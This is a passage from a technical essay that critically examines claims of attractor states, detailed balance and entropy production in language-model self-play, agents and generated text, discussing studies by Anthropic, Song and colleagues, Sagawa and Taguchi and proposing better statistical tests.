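More striking evidence that conversations reach this state comes from safety tests in which an automated auditor gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." Reaching the same state from such distant starting points is what an attractor requires. The other 87% did not reach it within 50 turns, so if the state was an attractor, those conversations were either outside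 its basin or slow to approach it.

Anthropic called it a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. In the transcripts, conversations seem to have stayed in this state once they reached it, but Anthropic published no measurement of how long they stayed and no test of whether they returned after being disturbed. When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual talk began, which is evidence against a strong pull toward the state.

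Later models behave differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.1 and disappeared from the 4.5 generation on. Instead, 66% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% of those with Opus 4.6 shrank to exchanges of single emoji, while 55% of those with Mythos Preview ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. The spiritual content therefore depended on how Anthropic had trained a particular generation, but several generations have slid into repetition.

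One explanation is that self-play amplifies small biases. Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, compares it to having an AI image generator repeatedly copy its own pictures, which tends to end in caricature. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, 30 replies would multiply the effusiveness by about 17. Amplification explains why the conversation departs from ordinary talk, but explaining why it then stays in one place requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how effusive a text can become.

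The lack of a task may matter as much. Anthropic observed that models with no outside goal soon drop any project they invent, and either try to end the exchange or drift into loops. The copies may run out of things to say after a few turns but, because the software keeps prompting them for replies, go on saying goodbye in whatever style their training made most likely. This would explain the early endings when the models could stop, the lower rate in conversations with a task, and Mythos Preview's circular farewells. It is also close to the house-style explanation of the debates. Anthropic leaves open whether the differences between models are personalities or "trained stylistic tendencies".

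Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by interrupting a conversation at turn 30, having a script ask one copy ordinary coding questions for five turns, and then reconnecting the two copies with no task. If the copies returned to spiritual talk much faster than they first reached it, the earlier text would be sustaining the state. If they took as long as before, the lack of a task would be enough to explain the state. If they never returned, the state would fail the third requirement.

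### Personas from random characters

*Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (Shigemura, 2025) uses much more of the physical vocabulary. The method turns a source of randomness, such as exchange rates, into a string of characters and extracts features such as its rhythm and density. A language model then introduces itself based on these features, and its output feeds into the next round. From 152 rounds, Shigemura reports three stable personas, "phase transitions" caused by the noise, and a repeating cycle from "Static" through "Resonance" and "Collapse" back to "Static". To judge such terms, it helps to ask which measurement would have shown that the phenomenon each one names was absent.

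A persona would have no attractor if it changed permanently after a disturbance, such as the researcher replacing one of its texts with another persona's. Shigemura's records follow each persona for only three to five rounds, although according to the paper a distinctive voice takes 50 to 100 to form. The procedure also gives more weight to outputs that match the original features, and its configuration files set target ranges for rhythm and punctuation, two of the quantities later used as the persona's signature. The weighting and targets build in some stability, so only a run without them could show whether the personas have any stability of their own.

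The stages would not form a cycle if they followed one another no more regularly than in a randomly shuffled sequence. None of these records is long enough to show two complete passes, which would take seven observations if each stage lasted one round. Shigemura also assigns each round a phase, an angle between 0 and 2π, based on its scores for coherence and emotion. Any point in a plane has an angle around a chosen centre, so a phase exists whether or not there is a cycle. The model's equations for change over time also include a sine wave, which oscillates regardless of the texts.

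"Phase transition" is the hardest term to justify. The nearest concept for a small system is a bifurcation, a change in the number or type of attractors as some parameter passes a critical value. To find one, a researcher would vary the amount of noise in small steps and look for a sudden change in the resulting personas. If the personas changed smoothly or not at all, there would be no transition. Getting different personas from different noise strings isn't evidence of a transition, because a model that samples at random can produce different personas from the same string.

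The statistical evidence for the three personas has a related weakness. Shigemura identified the personas from the collected texts and tested their stability and distinctness on the same texts, reporting differences with p < 0.01. Sorting texts by style produces groups that differ in style, even if the texts vary continuously. Two simple controls would help. One is to generate many introductions from a single string and check whether they vary less than introductions from different strings. The other is to sort a fresh set of texts by rules fixed in advance.

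## Detailed balance and potential functions

Talk of attractors suggests a landscape in which a conversation rolls downhill into a valley. Physicists call the height at each point a potential. A Markov chain's moves follow a potential only if the chain satisfies detailed balance, a much stricter condition than having a stationary distribution. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* that agents built on language models largely satisfy detailed balance. Their evidence is weaker than it appears in their main figures, and it comes from agents that keep no history.

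### Flows that cancel in pairs

Let π be the stationary distribution of a chain with transition matrix P. The chain satisfies detailed balance if, for every pair of states i and j,

πᵢPᵢⱼ = πⱼPⱼᵢ.

The left side is the share of turns on which a settled conversation moves from i to j, and the right side is the share on which it moves from j to i. Stationarity requires only that the total flow into each state equal the total flow out, while detailed balance requires the flows in the two directions between each pair of states to be equal. A record of the settled process then has the same statistics forwards and backwards, and physicists say the process is in equilibrium.

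With two states, detailed balance and stationarity are the same condition, because whatever leaves one state enters the other. In the earlier example of right and wrong answers, the long-run accuracy was 75%, so the flow from right to wrong (0.75 × 0.05) equals the flow from wrong to right (0.25 × 0.15). Every two-state chain with a stationary distribution passes this test, so passing it gives no information about the model.

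With three states, a distribution can be stationary without satisfying detailed balance. Suppose a conversation circles among work, family and health. At each turn it moves clockwise (from work to family, family to health, or health to work) with probability 0.6, moves the other way with probability 0.2, and stays on the same topic with probability 0.2. The stationary distribution is uniform, because if each topic has a third of the conversations, each will have ⅓(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = ⅓ at the next turn. Yet over 300 turns, a conversation moves from work to family about 60 times and back only about 20 times. This net clockwise movement continues even after the first five turns, when the starting topic hardly matters.

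Net flows in a steady state must form loops if nothing enters or leaves the system, as *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application* explains for chemical reactions. *Funneled potential and flux landscapes dictate the stabilities of both the states*, a study of how yeast cells divide, separates a transition matrix into a part with detailed balance and a part that only circulates. In the three-topic example, the balanced part moves in each direction with probability 0.2, and the circulating part adds 0.4 clockwise.

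### From loops to a potential

Kolmogorov's criterion, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, tests for detailed balance without using π. It applies to chains whose states can all reach one another. Detailed balance holds exactly when, for every loop of states, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions:

P₁₂P₂₃ … Pₙ₁ = P₁ₙ … P₃₂P₂₁.

For the three topics, the product of the transition probabilities is 0.6³ = 0.216 clockwise and 0.2³ = 0.008 counter-clockwise. The ratio is 27 rather than 1, so the chain, though stationary, is not in equilibrium.

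If every loop balances, each state i has a potential Vᵢ such that

log(Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼᵢ) = Vᵢ − Vⱼ.

To calculate the potential V, a researcher sets it to zero at one state, follows any route to another state and subtracts the log-ratio of each step. Because the loops balance, every route gives the same value. The stationary distribution is then proportional to e^(−V), so the chain spends most of its time where the potential is low. The calculation fails for the three topics because each clockwise step lowers V by log 3, or about 1.1, so a full circle from work back to work would give work a second value 3.3 below the first.

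One can still define V as −log π for any chain, which gives the three topics the same V. This V depends only on how often the chain visits each state, so it doesn't give the ratio of forward to backward moves. With detailed balance, differences in V do give this ratio, so one could use short experiments on pairs of states to find how often each state occurs in the long run.

A single score often satisfies detailed balance trivially. If it moves only between neighbouring levels, it has to return the way it came, so there are no loops that could be out of balance. The same is true of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and any other one-dimensional diffusion that reaches a stationary distribution. Two scores, however, can move in a cycle if, for example, warmth tends to raise agreement and agreement tends to lower warmth, and then no potential describes their motion.

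### Words whose letters add up to 100

Song and colleagues, physicists in Beijing, began with a word game in which A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on to Z as 26. The model receives a word whose letters add up to 100, such as WIZARDS, and has to reply with another, such as BUZZY. The current word is the whole state, so the agent has the Markov property by design.

Each of three models made 20,000 attempts. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5. Claude kept returning to ATTITUDE. All 3,500 of its attempts from PERSONAL led to ATTITUDE, but only 31 of its 3,542 attempts from ATTITUDE led to PERSONAL. The potential of PERSONAL is therefore log(3,542/31), or about 4.7, above that of ATTITUDE. Claude failed in 98% of its attempts from ATTITUDE because the letters had the wrong total or it repeated the word.

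Claude's transition counts can't test detailed balance. Claude moved in both directions only between ATTITUDE and three other words, and never between any two of those three. These moves form a star, which has no loops, so some potential would fit them exactly whatever the counts were. Claude also went from TURKEY to ATTITUDE 3,521 times and never back, which the researchers interpret as an effectively infinite potential for TURKEY.

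The results are better evidence for an attractor. The researchers started 100 chains from varied strings, some of them nonsense such as ZZXX, and ran each for ten steps. ATTITUDE appeared in 89 of Claude's chains, after an average of 2.3 steps, and in 99 of Gemini's, after an average of 1 step. Gemini then alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE, which is compatible with detailed balance because each move occurs as often as its reverse. A run that keeps repeating three paraphrases in the same order, like those described earlier, violates detailed balance.

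Only GPT-5 Nano produced enough different words for a loop test. Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words with transitions in both directions between every pair. For each triplet, they added the logarithms of the transition probabilities around the loop in one direction and then the other. The two sums agreed within sampling error.

### The "least action" estimate

To estimate a potential for a whole set of states, Song and colleagues give each state an unknown value V and each move from i to j a penalty of e^(−(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)/2). The penalty is below 1 for a downhill move and above 1 for an uphill one. They weight each penalty by the probability of the move and add up the results:

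S = Σ Pᵢⱼ e^(−(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)/2).

The chosen values of V minimize S, which is called the action. Because the exponential function is convex, S has no false minima where a numerical search could get stuck.

Suppose there are two states, and the model moves from i to j with probability 0.4 and back with probability 0.1. Let x = Vᵢ − Vⱼ. Then S = 0.4e^(−x/2) + 0.1e^(x/2), and its slope is zero when e^x = 0.4/0.1. S is therefore smallest at x = log 4, or about 1.4, which is the difference that detailed balance requires. With more states, the total weighted penalty for leaving each state equals the total for entering it at the minimum. If the whole chain satisfies detailed balance, the estimated difference in V for every pair of states equals the log-ratio of their forward and backward transition probabilities.

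The method returns a potential even when detailed balance fails. For the three topics, symmetry makes the best V the same everywhere. A constant V implies that forward and backward moves are equally likely, although the true ratio is 3. Evidence for detailed balance therefore has to come from how well the potential fits the ratios, not from finding a potential that minimises S. The name "least action" is an analogy, because the action in mechanics belongs to an object's whole path through time, whereas S is a sum over a table of transitions.

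### An agent that searches for formulas

The second agent looks for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Each state is a formula, and the prompt contains one earlier formula, a description of the data, and feedback on the fit. Over ten runs, the researchers recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas, of which 21,697 were distinct transitions. They found 620 triplets of formulas with moves in both directions between every pair, and the loops through them roughly balanced.

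They then estimated a potential for the formulas and found a correlation of 0.92 between its differences and the measured log-ratios. This agent used several language models and prompt templates. If two models each satisfy detailed balance with a different potential, a mixture of them generally doesn't, so balance across the pool would suggest that the models share preferences among formulas.

Song and colleagues also searched for an explicit rule that calculates V from a formula's features, such as its complexity. The best rule had 49 parameters. Among the 9,769 transitions with an estimated probability above 0.05, 69.56% lowered the V calculated by this rule, 25.83% raised it and 4.62% left it unchanged. Because 49 parameters are too few to store a separate value for each of thousands of formulas, this is good evidence that the models tend to produce some kinds of formula over others, though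 not necessarily those that fit the measurements better.

The figure doesn't test detailed balance, however, because a chain can mostly move downhill and still circulate. The threshold also admits very weak evidence, because if the researchers recorded fewer than 20 transitions from a formula, a transition seen only once has an estimated probability above 0.05.

### How much the loops can show

A potential has one free value per state. If E pairs of states have moves in both directions, and these pairs connect N states in C separate pieces, the number of independent loops is

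E − N + C.

If the measured transitions form no loops, some potential fits every measured ratio exactly, whatever the agent does. Each independent loop adds one condition that the data could violate. Triplets that share a pair of states are not fully independent, so 620 triplets are weaker evidence than 620 independent tests.

The supplement reports the same analysis for three more tasks and two control agents. One task asks for five-letter words beginning with S, another for numbers whose digits add up to 15, and the third for words whose letter total is divisible by 10. In the controls, a model predicts the next integer in a random string, and a program uses that prediction as the seed for a new random string.

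The researchers also calculated two reference values for each correlation. For the "floor", they sent each state's transitions to random targets. For the "ceiling", they simulated data from a chain that satisfies detailed balance. The table orders the agents by the number of two-way pairs per state.

| Agent | States | Two-way pairs | Pairs per state | Correlation | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
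| Letter total divisible by 10 | 69 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Formulas | 7,484 | 1,317 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Digits adding up to 15 | 41 | 15 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Letter total of 100, GPT-5 Nano | 645 | 329 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words with S | 206 | 240 | 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random strings, Qwen 2.5 | 66 | 172 | 2.61 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
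| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 64 | 455 | 7.11 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Song and colleagues conclude that agents tend towards detailed balance when their states have a meaning the model can understand. But the correlation falls almost steadily as the number of pairs per state increases, as one would expect if a potential fits sparse data easily. The pairs-per-state ratios are rough because not every state enters the fit. The GPT-5 Nano control has at least 392 independent loops (455 − 64 + 1), whereas the seven pairs in the first row may contain none.

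The ceilings show that a densely connected agent could have scored highly, so the controls seem to violate detailed balance. The floors are less reliable for sparse data. By a rough count, sending the formula agent's transitions to random targets would leave it with at most a few dozen two-way pairs, instead of 1,317. The S-word task is probably the most informative about meaningful states because it has the most pairs per state of the five. Its correlation is 0.58, well below the 0.88 that detailed balance would give.

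Song and colleagues also calculated the 0.92 correlation on the same samples they had used to fit the potential. When they kept only pairs in which both formulas had at least 50 recorded transitions, the correlation fell to 0.82. The errors had been slightly smaller than sampling noise alone would produce, but across these 615 pairs the squared errors were about 1.2 times the expected size, and chance would typically shift that ratio by only 0.06. The researchers attribute this to a slight mismatch between a potential fitted to all the samples and a well-sampled subset, but small violations of detailed balance would have the same effect.

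In the formula agent, about 93% of the connected pairs had moves in only one direction, so they could not enter the test. Song and colleagues checked that the fitted potential was broadly consistent with the missing reverse moves, but most of these pairs had only one observed move. A loop also enters the test only if all six of its moves occur, so loops with a strong preferred direction tend to be excluded.

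Sampling noise also hides violations. If a researcher samples ten replies from each of the three topics, the expected counts for each topic are six clockwise moves and two counter-clockwise ones. The logarithm of the loop ratio is 3.3, with a standard error of about 1.4, so even a ratio of 27 would be barely detectable in one loop. With 100 replies per topic, the standard error falls to 0.45. GPT-5 Nano made each distinct transition in the word game about 2.1 times on average, compared with 7.6 times in the control, so violations were also easier to detect in the control.

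A better test would be to leave one pair out of each loop, fit the potential to the remaining pairs and predict the missing ratio. Researchers could also choose a few dozen words and sample every possible move between them thousands of times, since repeating the word game on that scale would take little compute.

### Potentials, rules and favourite words

Song and colleagues suggest that language models work by learning potentials instead of sets of rules and strategies. Detailed balance can't distinguish the two, because a set of rules can also satisfy it. The Metropolis algorithm, for example, is a short list of rules designed to satisfy detailed balance. Other rules, such as always replying with the next word in alphabetical order, violate it.

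Detailed balance can hold even when a model's output doesn't depend on its current state. Suppose a model chooses each word g with a fixed probability q(g), whatever the prompt word is. The product of probabilities around any loop is then the same in both directions, because it contains the same factors. The potential is −log q, which reflects only how likely the model is to choose each word. Detailed balance also holds if the model is more likely to choose words similar to the prompt word, as long as similarity is symmetric.

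This is a natural null model for the word game. Claude's choices don't fit its simplest form, since TURKEY followed BUZZY in about a third of attempts and never followed any other word. But the version that includes similarity might fit, and it involves no sense of a goal. Researchers could ask for valid words without giving a prompt word, then check whether the word frequencies predict the fitted potential.

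A potential also describes only part of a model's behaviour. It fixes the ratio of forward to backward moves but not how often either occurs, as stated in the supplement. Two agents could have the same potential even if one often moves between two words and the other almost never does.

The paper describes its result as the first macroscopic law of language-model generation that doesn't depend on details of the model. At least one kind of generation, resampling words in masked language models, breaks this law. Sana and colleagues compared the two orders of changing a pair of words in these models and found a mismatch. Their comparison is in effect a loop test, because making both changes in one order and undoing them in the other makes a loop of four texts, so the mismatch means that the resampling violates detailed balance.

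### What changes in a conversation

Song and colleagues' agents can return to an earlier word or formula, but the full text of an ordinary conversation never repeats, so it trivially violates detailed balance. Any claim of detailed balance in a conversation must therefore be about labels or scores.

Labels allow two tests of detailed balance, which need different assumptions. The flow test counts moves from label i to label j and from j to i. It doesn't need the Markov property, but the labels must have reached a stationary distribution, because a gradually fading persona produces more moves away from it than back. The loop test compares conditional probabilities, so it can use conversations that haven't settled, but it needs the Markov property, which most labels probably lack.

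Observed flows can balance even when the underlying process doesn't. *Identification and quantification of irreversibility in stochastic systems* points out that net flows can stay hidden when researchers observe only part of a system. If a researcher merges family and health into "private life", the three-topic conversation has only two labels, and the flows between them balance perfectly. Net flows in settled conversations are stronger evidence about the underlying process, because merging states or dropping details can't create them.

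Many conversations probably have a direction. For example, a customer complains, describes the problem and accepts a refund, seldom in the reverse order. A conversation that ends there has no stationary distribution over these stages, so detailed balance hardly applies. If the customer starts again with another complaint, the stages form a loop with a clear direction, but much of that direction comes from the customer.

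*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) applies equilibrium ideas to agents that do exchange messages. In over 10,000 communities, language-model agents discussed mathematics questions and political statements and revised their opinions. The model assumes that agents tend, with some randomness, to move towards lower "social pressure". From the initial opinions alone, it predicted individual trajectories better than standard baselines, and it also worked on networks it had not been fitted to. These predictions are a more demanding test than a correlation on the fitted data, but their accuracy doesn't establish detailed balance. In the fitted model, agents with the correct answer exert the strongest pull, and this unequal influence can produce circulation.

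### Looking for circulation

Biologists and neuroscientists usually look for violations of detailed balance, because living systems use energy to drive processes in one direction. In *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020) used entropy production, which is positive whenever there is a net flow around a loop, to measure violations in images of whole-brain activity. The brain nearly satisfied detailed balance at rest and strongly violated it during demanding physical and mental tasks. In simulations with an Ising model, they showed that unequal interactions between small elements can cause large-scale violations.

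Other studies reduce a complicated system to a few variables and look for loops in the resulting space. *Methods and Measures for Investigating Microscale Motility* traces this method to research on the beating of a single cilium, a hair-like structure that an alga uses to swim. *Inferring cell state by quantitative motility analysis reveals a dynamic state system* applied it to muscle stem cells, dividing combined measures of their movement into bins and counting the transitions between them. *Active membrane deformations of a minimal synthetic cell* described the changing shape of an artificial cell's outline, added up the flow around closed loops and calculated how many standard deviations the average was from zero.

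Researchers could adapt this method to conversations by scoring each reply for two properties, such as warmth and agreement. They would run many long conversations with a simulated user, discard the early turns and divide the two scores into bins. The net number of times a conversation goes round a loop of bins would measure its circulation. If the settled process is reversible, each sequence of scores is as likely as its reverse. The researchers could therefore repeatedly reverse a random half of the conversations to estimate how much circulation arises by chance.

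A judge that scores each reply in isolation, with constant error rates, adds noise but can't create circulation. A judge that also reads the earlier replies can create it, because its errors may depend on them. Weaker circulation takes more data to detect. In a three-state loop like the topic example, if the probabilities of moving in each direction are 0.6 and 0.2, the circulation would show up within a single conversation of 100 turns. If they are 0.42 and 0.38, it would take about 2,000 turns to reach two standard errors.

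To find out whether the model or the user causes the circulation, the researchers could replace the user's messages with ones drawn at random from a fixed list. Any circulation that remained would come from the model and its context. They could also compare aimless self-play with work on a task, as Lynn and colleagues compared brain activity at rest and during tasks.

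## Fluctuation theorems and entropy production

Entropy production measures how far a process departs from detailed balance by comparing the probability of a sequence of events with the probability of the same events in reverse order. In physics, this comparison gives the heat that the process releases, and fluctuation theorems restrict how much the result can vary from run to run. Researchers can make the same comparison exactly for text from a language model. The theorems then hold automatically, but the result has no connection with heat.

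### How a ratio of probabilities becomes heat

Suppose an experimenter repeatedly stretches a molecule in water between the same two lengths. The water jostles the molecule, so the work W differs from run to run. In 1997 the physicist Christopher Jarzynski proved that, for runs that start in equilibrium,

average of e^(−W/kT) = e^(−ΔF/kT).

Here T is the temperature of the water, k is Boltzmann's constant and ΔF is the free-energy difference, which is the work required if the stretching is infinitely slow. The second law of thermodynamics implies only that the average work is at least ΔF. Jarzynski's result is an exact equation, so experimenters can use it to find ΔF from fast, irregular runs.

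In 1999 Gavin Crooks compared the stretching with the reverse procedure, in which the molecule relaxes. If P_F(W) is the probability that stretching takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that relaxing gives the same amount back, then

P_F(W)/P_R(−W) = e^((W − ΔF)/kT).

In 2005, Udo Seifert extended these ideas to single paths of a randomly moving system. He added the change in the system's entropy to the entropy released into the surroundings. If σ is this total for one path, in units of k, the average of e^(−σ) is 1 for any duration and any starting distribution. *Experimentally accessible measurement of irreversibility in stochastic systems by categorizing single-molecule displacements* (2025) uses the corresponding relation for a single step, in which e^σ is the probability of a displacement divided by the probability of its reverse. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility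 for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2002 experiment that confirmed a fluctuation theorem with colloidal particles.

Heat enters these results through a condition called local detailed balance. It assumes that the surroundings are in equilibrium at temperature T and that each move exchanges energy with them. If q is the heat released when the system moves from i to j, then

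log[P(i→j)/P(j→i)] = q/kT.

A move that is three times as probable as its reverse therefore releases kT log 3, or about 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Unlike ordinary detailed balance, this condition allows net flows. For example, an outside force can drive a particle around a ring, and the particle releases heat on every lap. Physicists can test the condition because they can measure heat and count moves separately.

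No such relation connects a token's probability with heat. A language model performs nearly the same calculations whether it produces a likely or an unlikely token, and its temperature setting is only a number in the softmax formula. A fluctuation theorem can still be informative if another measurable quantity replaces heat. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Social Imitation beyond Energetics* (2025) derives one for people who copy each other's opinions, using flows of opinion instead of flows of energy.

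### Why the average is always 1

Let P(x) be the probability of a path x, and let Q(x) be the probability that some chosen backward process produces the reverse of x. The entropy production of the path is σ(x) = log[P(x)/Q(x)]. The integral fluctuation theorem follows in two lines:

average of e^(−σ) = Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x)
= Σ Q(x) = 1.

This requires only that the backward probabilities sum to 1 and that P(x) is positive wherever Q(x) is. Because the exponential function is convex, it also follows that the average of σ can't be negative. Single paths can have a negative σ, but strongly negative values are rare. For example, the probability that σ is −5 or lower is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

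The backward process need not be related to time. If two possible paths have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and each is given a backward probability of 0.5, then e^(−σ) is 0.625 for the first path and 2.5 for the second, and its average is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. With backward probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the two values are 0.125 and 4.5, and the average is again 1. But the average of σ rises from 0.19 to 1.36.

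If a researcher calculates σ from the same model that generated the paths, an average of 1 therefore confirms that the code works. It doesn't reveal a law of conversation, since the result is a mathematical identity. A different average points to a programming error, too few samples or a violation of the condition on P and Q. Nucleus sampling can violate this condition because it gives many tokens zero probability. The average then falls below 1 if the backward process allows texts that the sampler can't produce, and σ is infinite for any text whose reverse contains a forbidden token.

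### Entropy production in the three-topic conversation

The conversation that circles among work, family and health moves clockwise with probability 0.6, moves back with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays on the same topic. Once it has settled, all topics are equally common, so only the moves contribute to σ. Each clockwise move adds log 3, and each move back subtracts log 3. The average entropy production is therefore

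0.6 log 3 − 0.2 log 3 = 0.4 log 3 ≈ 0.44 nats per turn,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Over 100 turns this comes to 44 nats, so a typical record is about 10¹⁹ times as probable as its reverse.

Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, instead measures how unpredictable the next step is. In this example it is 0.95 nats per turn. If the conversation always moved clockwise, its Shannon entropy would be zero and its entropy production infinite, because the reverse moves would never occur. *ERGO* (2025) tracks the average Shannon entropy of a model's next-token probabilities and treats a rise between turns as growing uncertainty. As Sagawa points out, a method for detecting hallucinations calls such an average an "entropy production rate", although it involves no time reversal. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) explains that the Shannon entropy rate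 is the same for a text read forwards or backwards, so it can't be used to tell the direction of time, even though language itself has a direction.

The integral theorem tests a chain fitted to actual conversations when σ is computed from the chain and the paths come from the conversations themselves. Suppose half of all conversations follow the probabilities above, while the other half move in each direction with probability 0.4. A chain fitted to all the conversations moves clockwise with probability 0.5 and back with probability 0.3, so σ = log(5/3) for each net clockwise move. The average of e^(−σ) is exactly 1 over one turn but about 1.54 over ten turns, which shows that the chain is wrong. The earlier tests of the Markov property can detect the same error, and they usually have less trouble with rare paths that dominate the average.

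### Reversing a language model's text

Sagawa applied entropy production to language models by having the same model score a text in both directions. For a text of T tokens,

σ = log P(y₁, y₂, …, y_T) − log P(y_T, …, y₂, y₁).

The second term is the probability that the model would write the tokens in reverse order, starting from the same initial context. The average of σ over texts that the model generates is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forward and backward distributions.

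This calculation doesn't require the Markov property. For most processes with long memories, a researcher would have to estimate the probability of each event given its whole history, which is difficult because long histories rarely recur in the data. A language model provides these probabilities directly. A researcher can therefore calculate σ with two scoring passes, one for the original text and one for the reversed text, without generating text from the backward process.

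Inferring the earlier part of a text differs from reading the text backwards. In Sagawa's example, a child doesn't study and the mother gets angry. Her anger is good evidence that the child hasn't studied, but the backward process gives the probability that she gets angry first and the child then doesn't study, which is low. Sagawa proves that the average of σ equals the total gap between the best inference about each earlier token and the model's prediction when it reads backwards. Part of the gap comes from information lost in the model's internal summary of the text, and the rest from using its forward predictions in reverse. The average therefore depends on the model as well as on any direction in the text. Estimating the two parts separately is still an open problem.

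Reversing the order of individual tokens turns "This is a book" into "book a is This". The resulting σ is large mainly because the reversed text is ungrammatical. Sagawa therefore also reversed the order of sentences while leaving each sentence intact.

He tested both methods on GPT-2, using 516 samples of 120 tokens at temperature 1 without nucleus sampling. For sentence reversal, he cut each sample after its last complete sentence and excluded the roughly 3% that had none. The average σ was positive for both methods, but much smaller per token for sentence reversal. It fell further when he reversed groups of two or three sentences. A figure for entropy production means little unless the researcher also states what was reversed.

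Sagawa checked the integral theorem only on five-token texts, at temperatures of 3 and 4, with 5,000 samples each. The average of e^(−σ) moved towards 1, which he calls a consistency check because the theorem follows from the definition. The check is impractical for longer texts. If σ is near 100 for almost every sample, e^(−σ) is almost zero for those samples, and the texts that would bring the average up to 1 are too rare to be sampled.

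He also states that σ doesn't directly measure the heat or energy use of the hardware that runs the model. Under certain assumptions, it gives a lower limit on the hardware's entropy production. How close the limit comes is unknown, but it is probably far too low to be useful. At room temperature, 44 nats correspond to about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat, and a 500-watt chip releases more than 10²¹ times that every second.

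### Causal stories and unordered facts

To test whether σ reflects the order of events, Sagawa had five language models each write 100 causal and 100 non-causal texts, all four sentences long. The causal texts told a story, such as a glass slipping from someone's hand, falling, breaking and leaving a stain. The non-causal texts listed unrelated facts, for instance about a library. All sentences in a text began with the same noun phrase, and the prompt banned pronouns and connecting words.

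GPT-2 and Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about 30 times larger, then scored every text in both directions. The table gives the effect size r for each comparison, defined as the share of pairs in which the causal text has the higher σ per token minus the share in which the non-causal text does. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Texts written by | GPT-2, tokens | GPT-2, sentences | Qwen3-4B, tokens | Qwen3-4B, sentences |
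|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.34* | +0.46* | −0.34* | +0.57* |
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.20* | +0.27* | −0.32* | +0.38* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.10 | +0.26* | +0.19* | +0.44* |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.35* |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | −0.46* | +0.09 | −0.24* | +0.16* |

The sign of the effect depends on which model wrote the texts when tokens are reversed. With sentence reversal, the causal texts score higher in all ten comparisons, and the difference is significant in three of the five with GPT-2 and all five with Qwen. An r of +0.46 means that the causal text scored higher in about 73% of pairs. The weakest of Qwen's five results has p = 0.045, so it would not be significant after correction for multiple tests.

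Sagawa listed several limits. Texts were labeled "causal" based only on what the prompt asked for, and the two kinds of text may also differ in style. Sentence reversal can't distinguish causation from order in time or from storytelling conventions. Because GPT-2 and Qwen didn't generate these texts, no theorem guarantees that the averages are positive. He therefore doesn't claim that σ is a general measure of causal structure.

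### A zero for a single text

In *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, Taguchi (2026) starts from the last of these limits. He reproduced Sagawa's statistics and disputes none of the measured numbers. He accepts that the theorem applies to texts GPT-2 samples itself, and his objection concerns the prepared stories and lists.

The theorem is about an average over the model's own texts, which is zero only if reversal leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. For a single text, no theorem establishes which score would mean "no direction", so a score of 0.35 nats per token is neither large nor small in itself. Taguchi shows that the theorem holds for any one-to-one rearrangement, not just reversal, which would include always swapping the second and third sentences.

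Sagawa's comparison of stories and lists doesn't need a zero, because it only determines which group scores higher. A zero is necessary to say how much of a score is due to causal order. Taguchi obtains one by scoring the four sentences of each text in all 24 possible orders. For each order he calculates

Δ = (log-probability of the order − log-probability of its reverse) / number of tokens.

Reversing an order changes the sign of Δ, so the 24 values form 12 pairs that cancel and are centred exactly on zero. He then ranks the original order among the 24 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means it doesn't stand out.

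Across five models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-4B, the median rank was 0.94 for the stories and 0.85 for the lists. Most of the rise above 0.5 therefore also appears in the lists, whose order is supposedly arbitrary. Ranks can't exceed 1, which might compress the difference between the two groups, so Taguchi also measured Δ in standard deviations of each text's 24 values. On that scale, causal order accounts for between 8 and 15% of the median distance from zero.

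The rest may come from continuity of topic, or from a language model having written the sentences in that order. Taguchi also mentions pronouns, but Sagawa's prompt excluded them. Scoring texts written by people would help separate these explanations, but neither researcher has done so.

The percentage depends on the labels being right and the lists being the proper baseline. It also describes the median text, and the groups differ more at the top of the scale. With Qwen, the original order had the highest Δ of all 24 orders in 40% of the stories but only 15% of the lists. So causal order makes a small difference to the typical text and a larger one to some texts. The raw values depend heavily on the model that scores them. On the same texts, the median Δ was 0.35 with GPT-2 and 0.61 with Qwen.

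Taguchi also compared the probabilities that the masked models BERT and LLaDA give a text when they build it up from left to right and from right to left. For each text, the two probabilities are equal if all of a model's predictions come from a single distribution. The median difference had opposite signs for the two models on four of the five sets of texts, so it mainly reflected each model's internal inconsistency, of the kind that Sana and colleagues had found.

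### Turning a conversation around

Apparently nobody has yet published a measurement of entropy production over the turns of a conversation. Sagawa's method suggests how to define it. Let x₁, …, x_N be the turns, each consisting of a user's message u and the model's reply a. Turn-level reversal keeps each turn intact, leaves the system prompt at the beginning and reverses the order of the turns:

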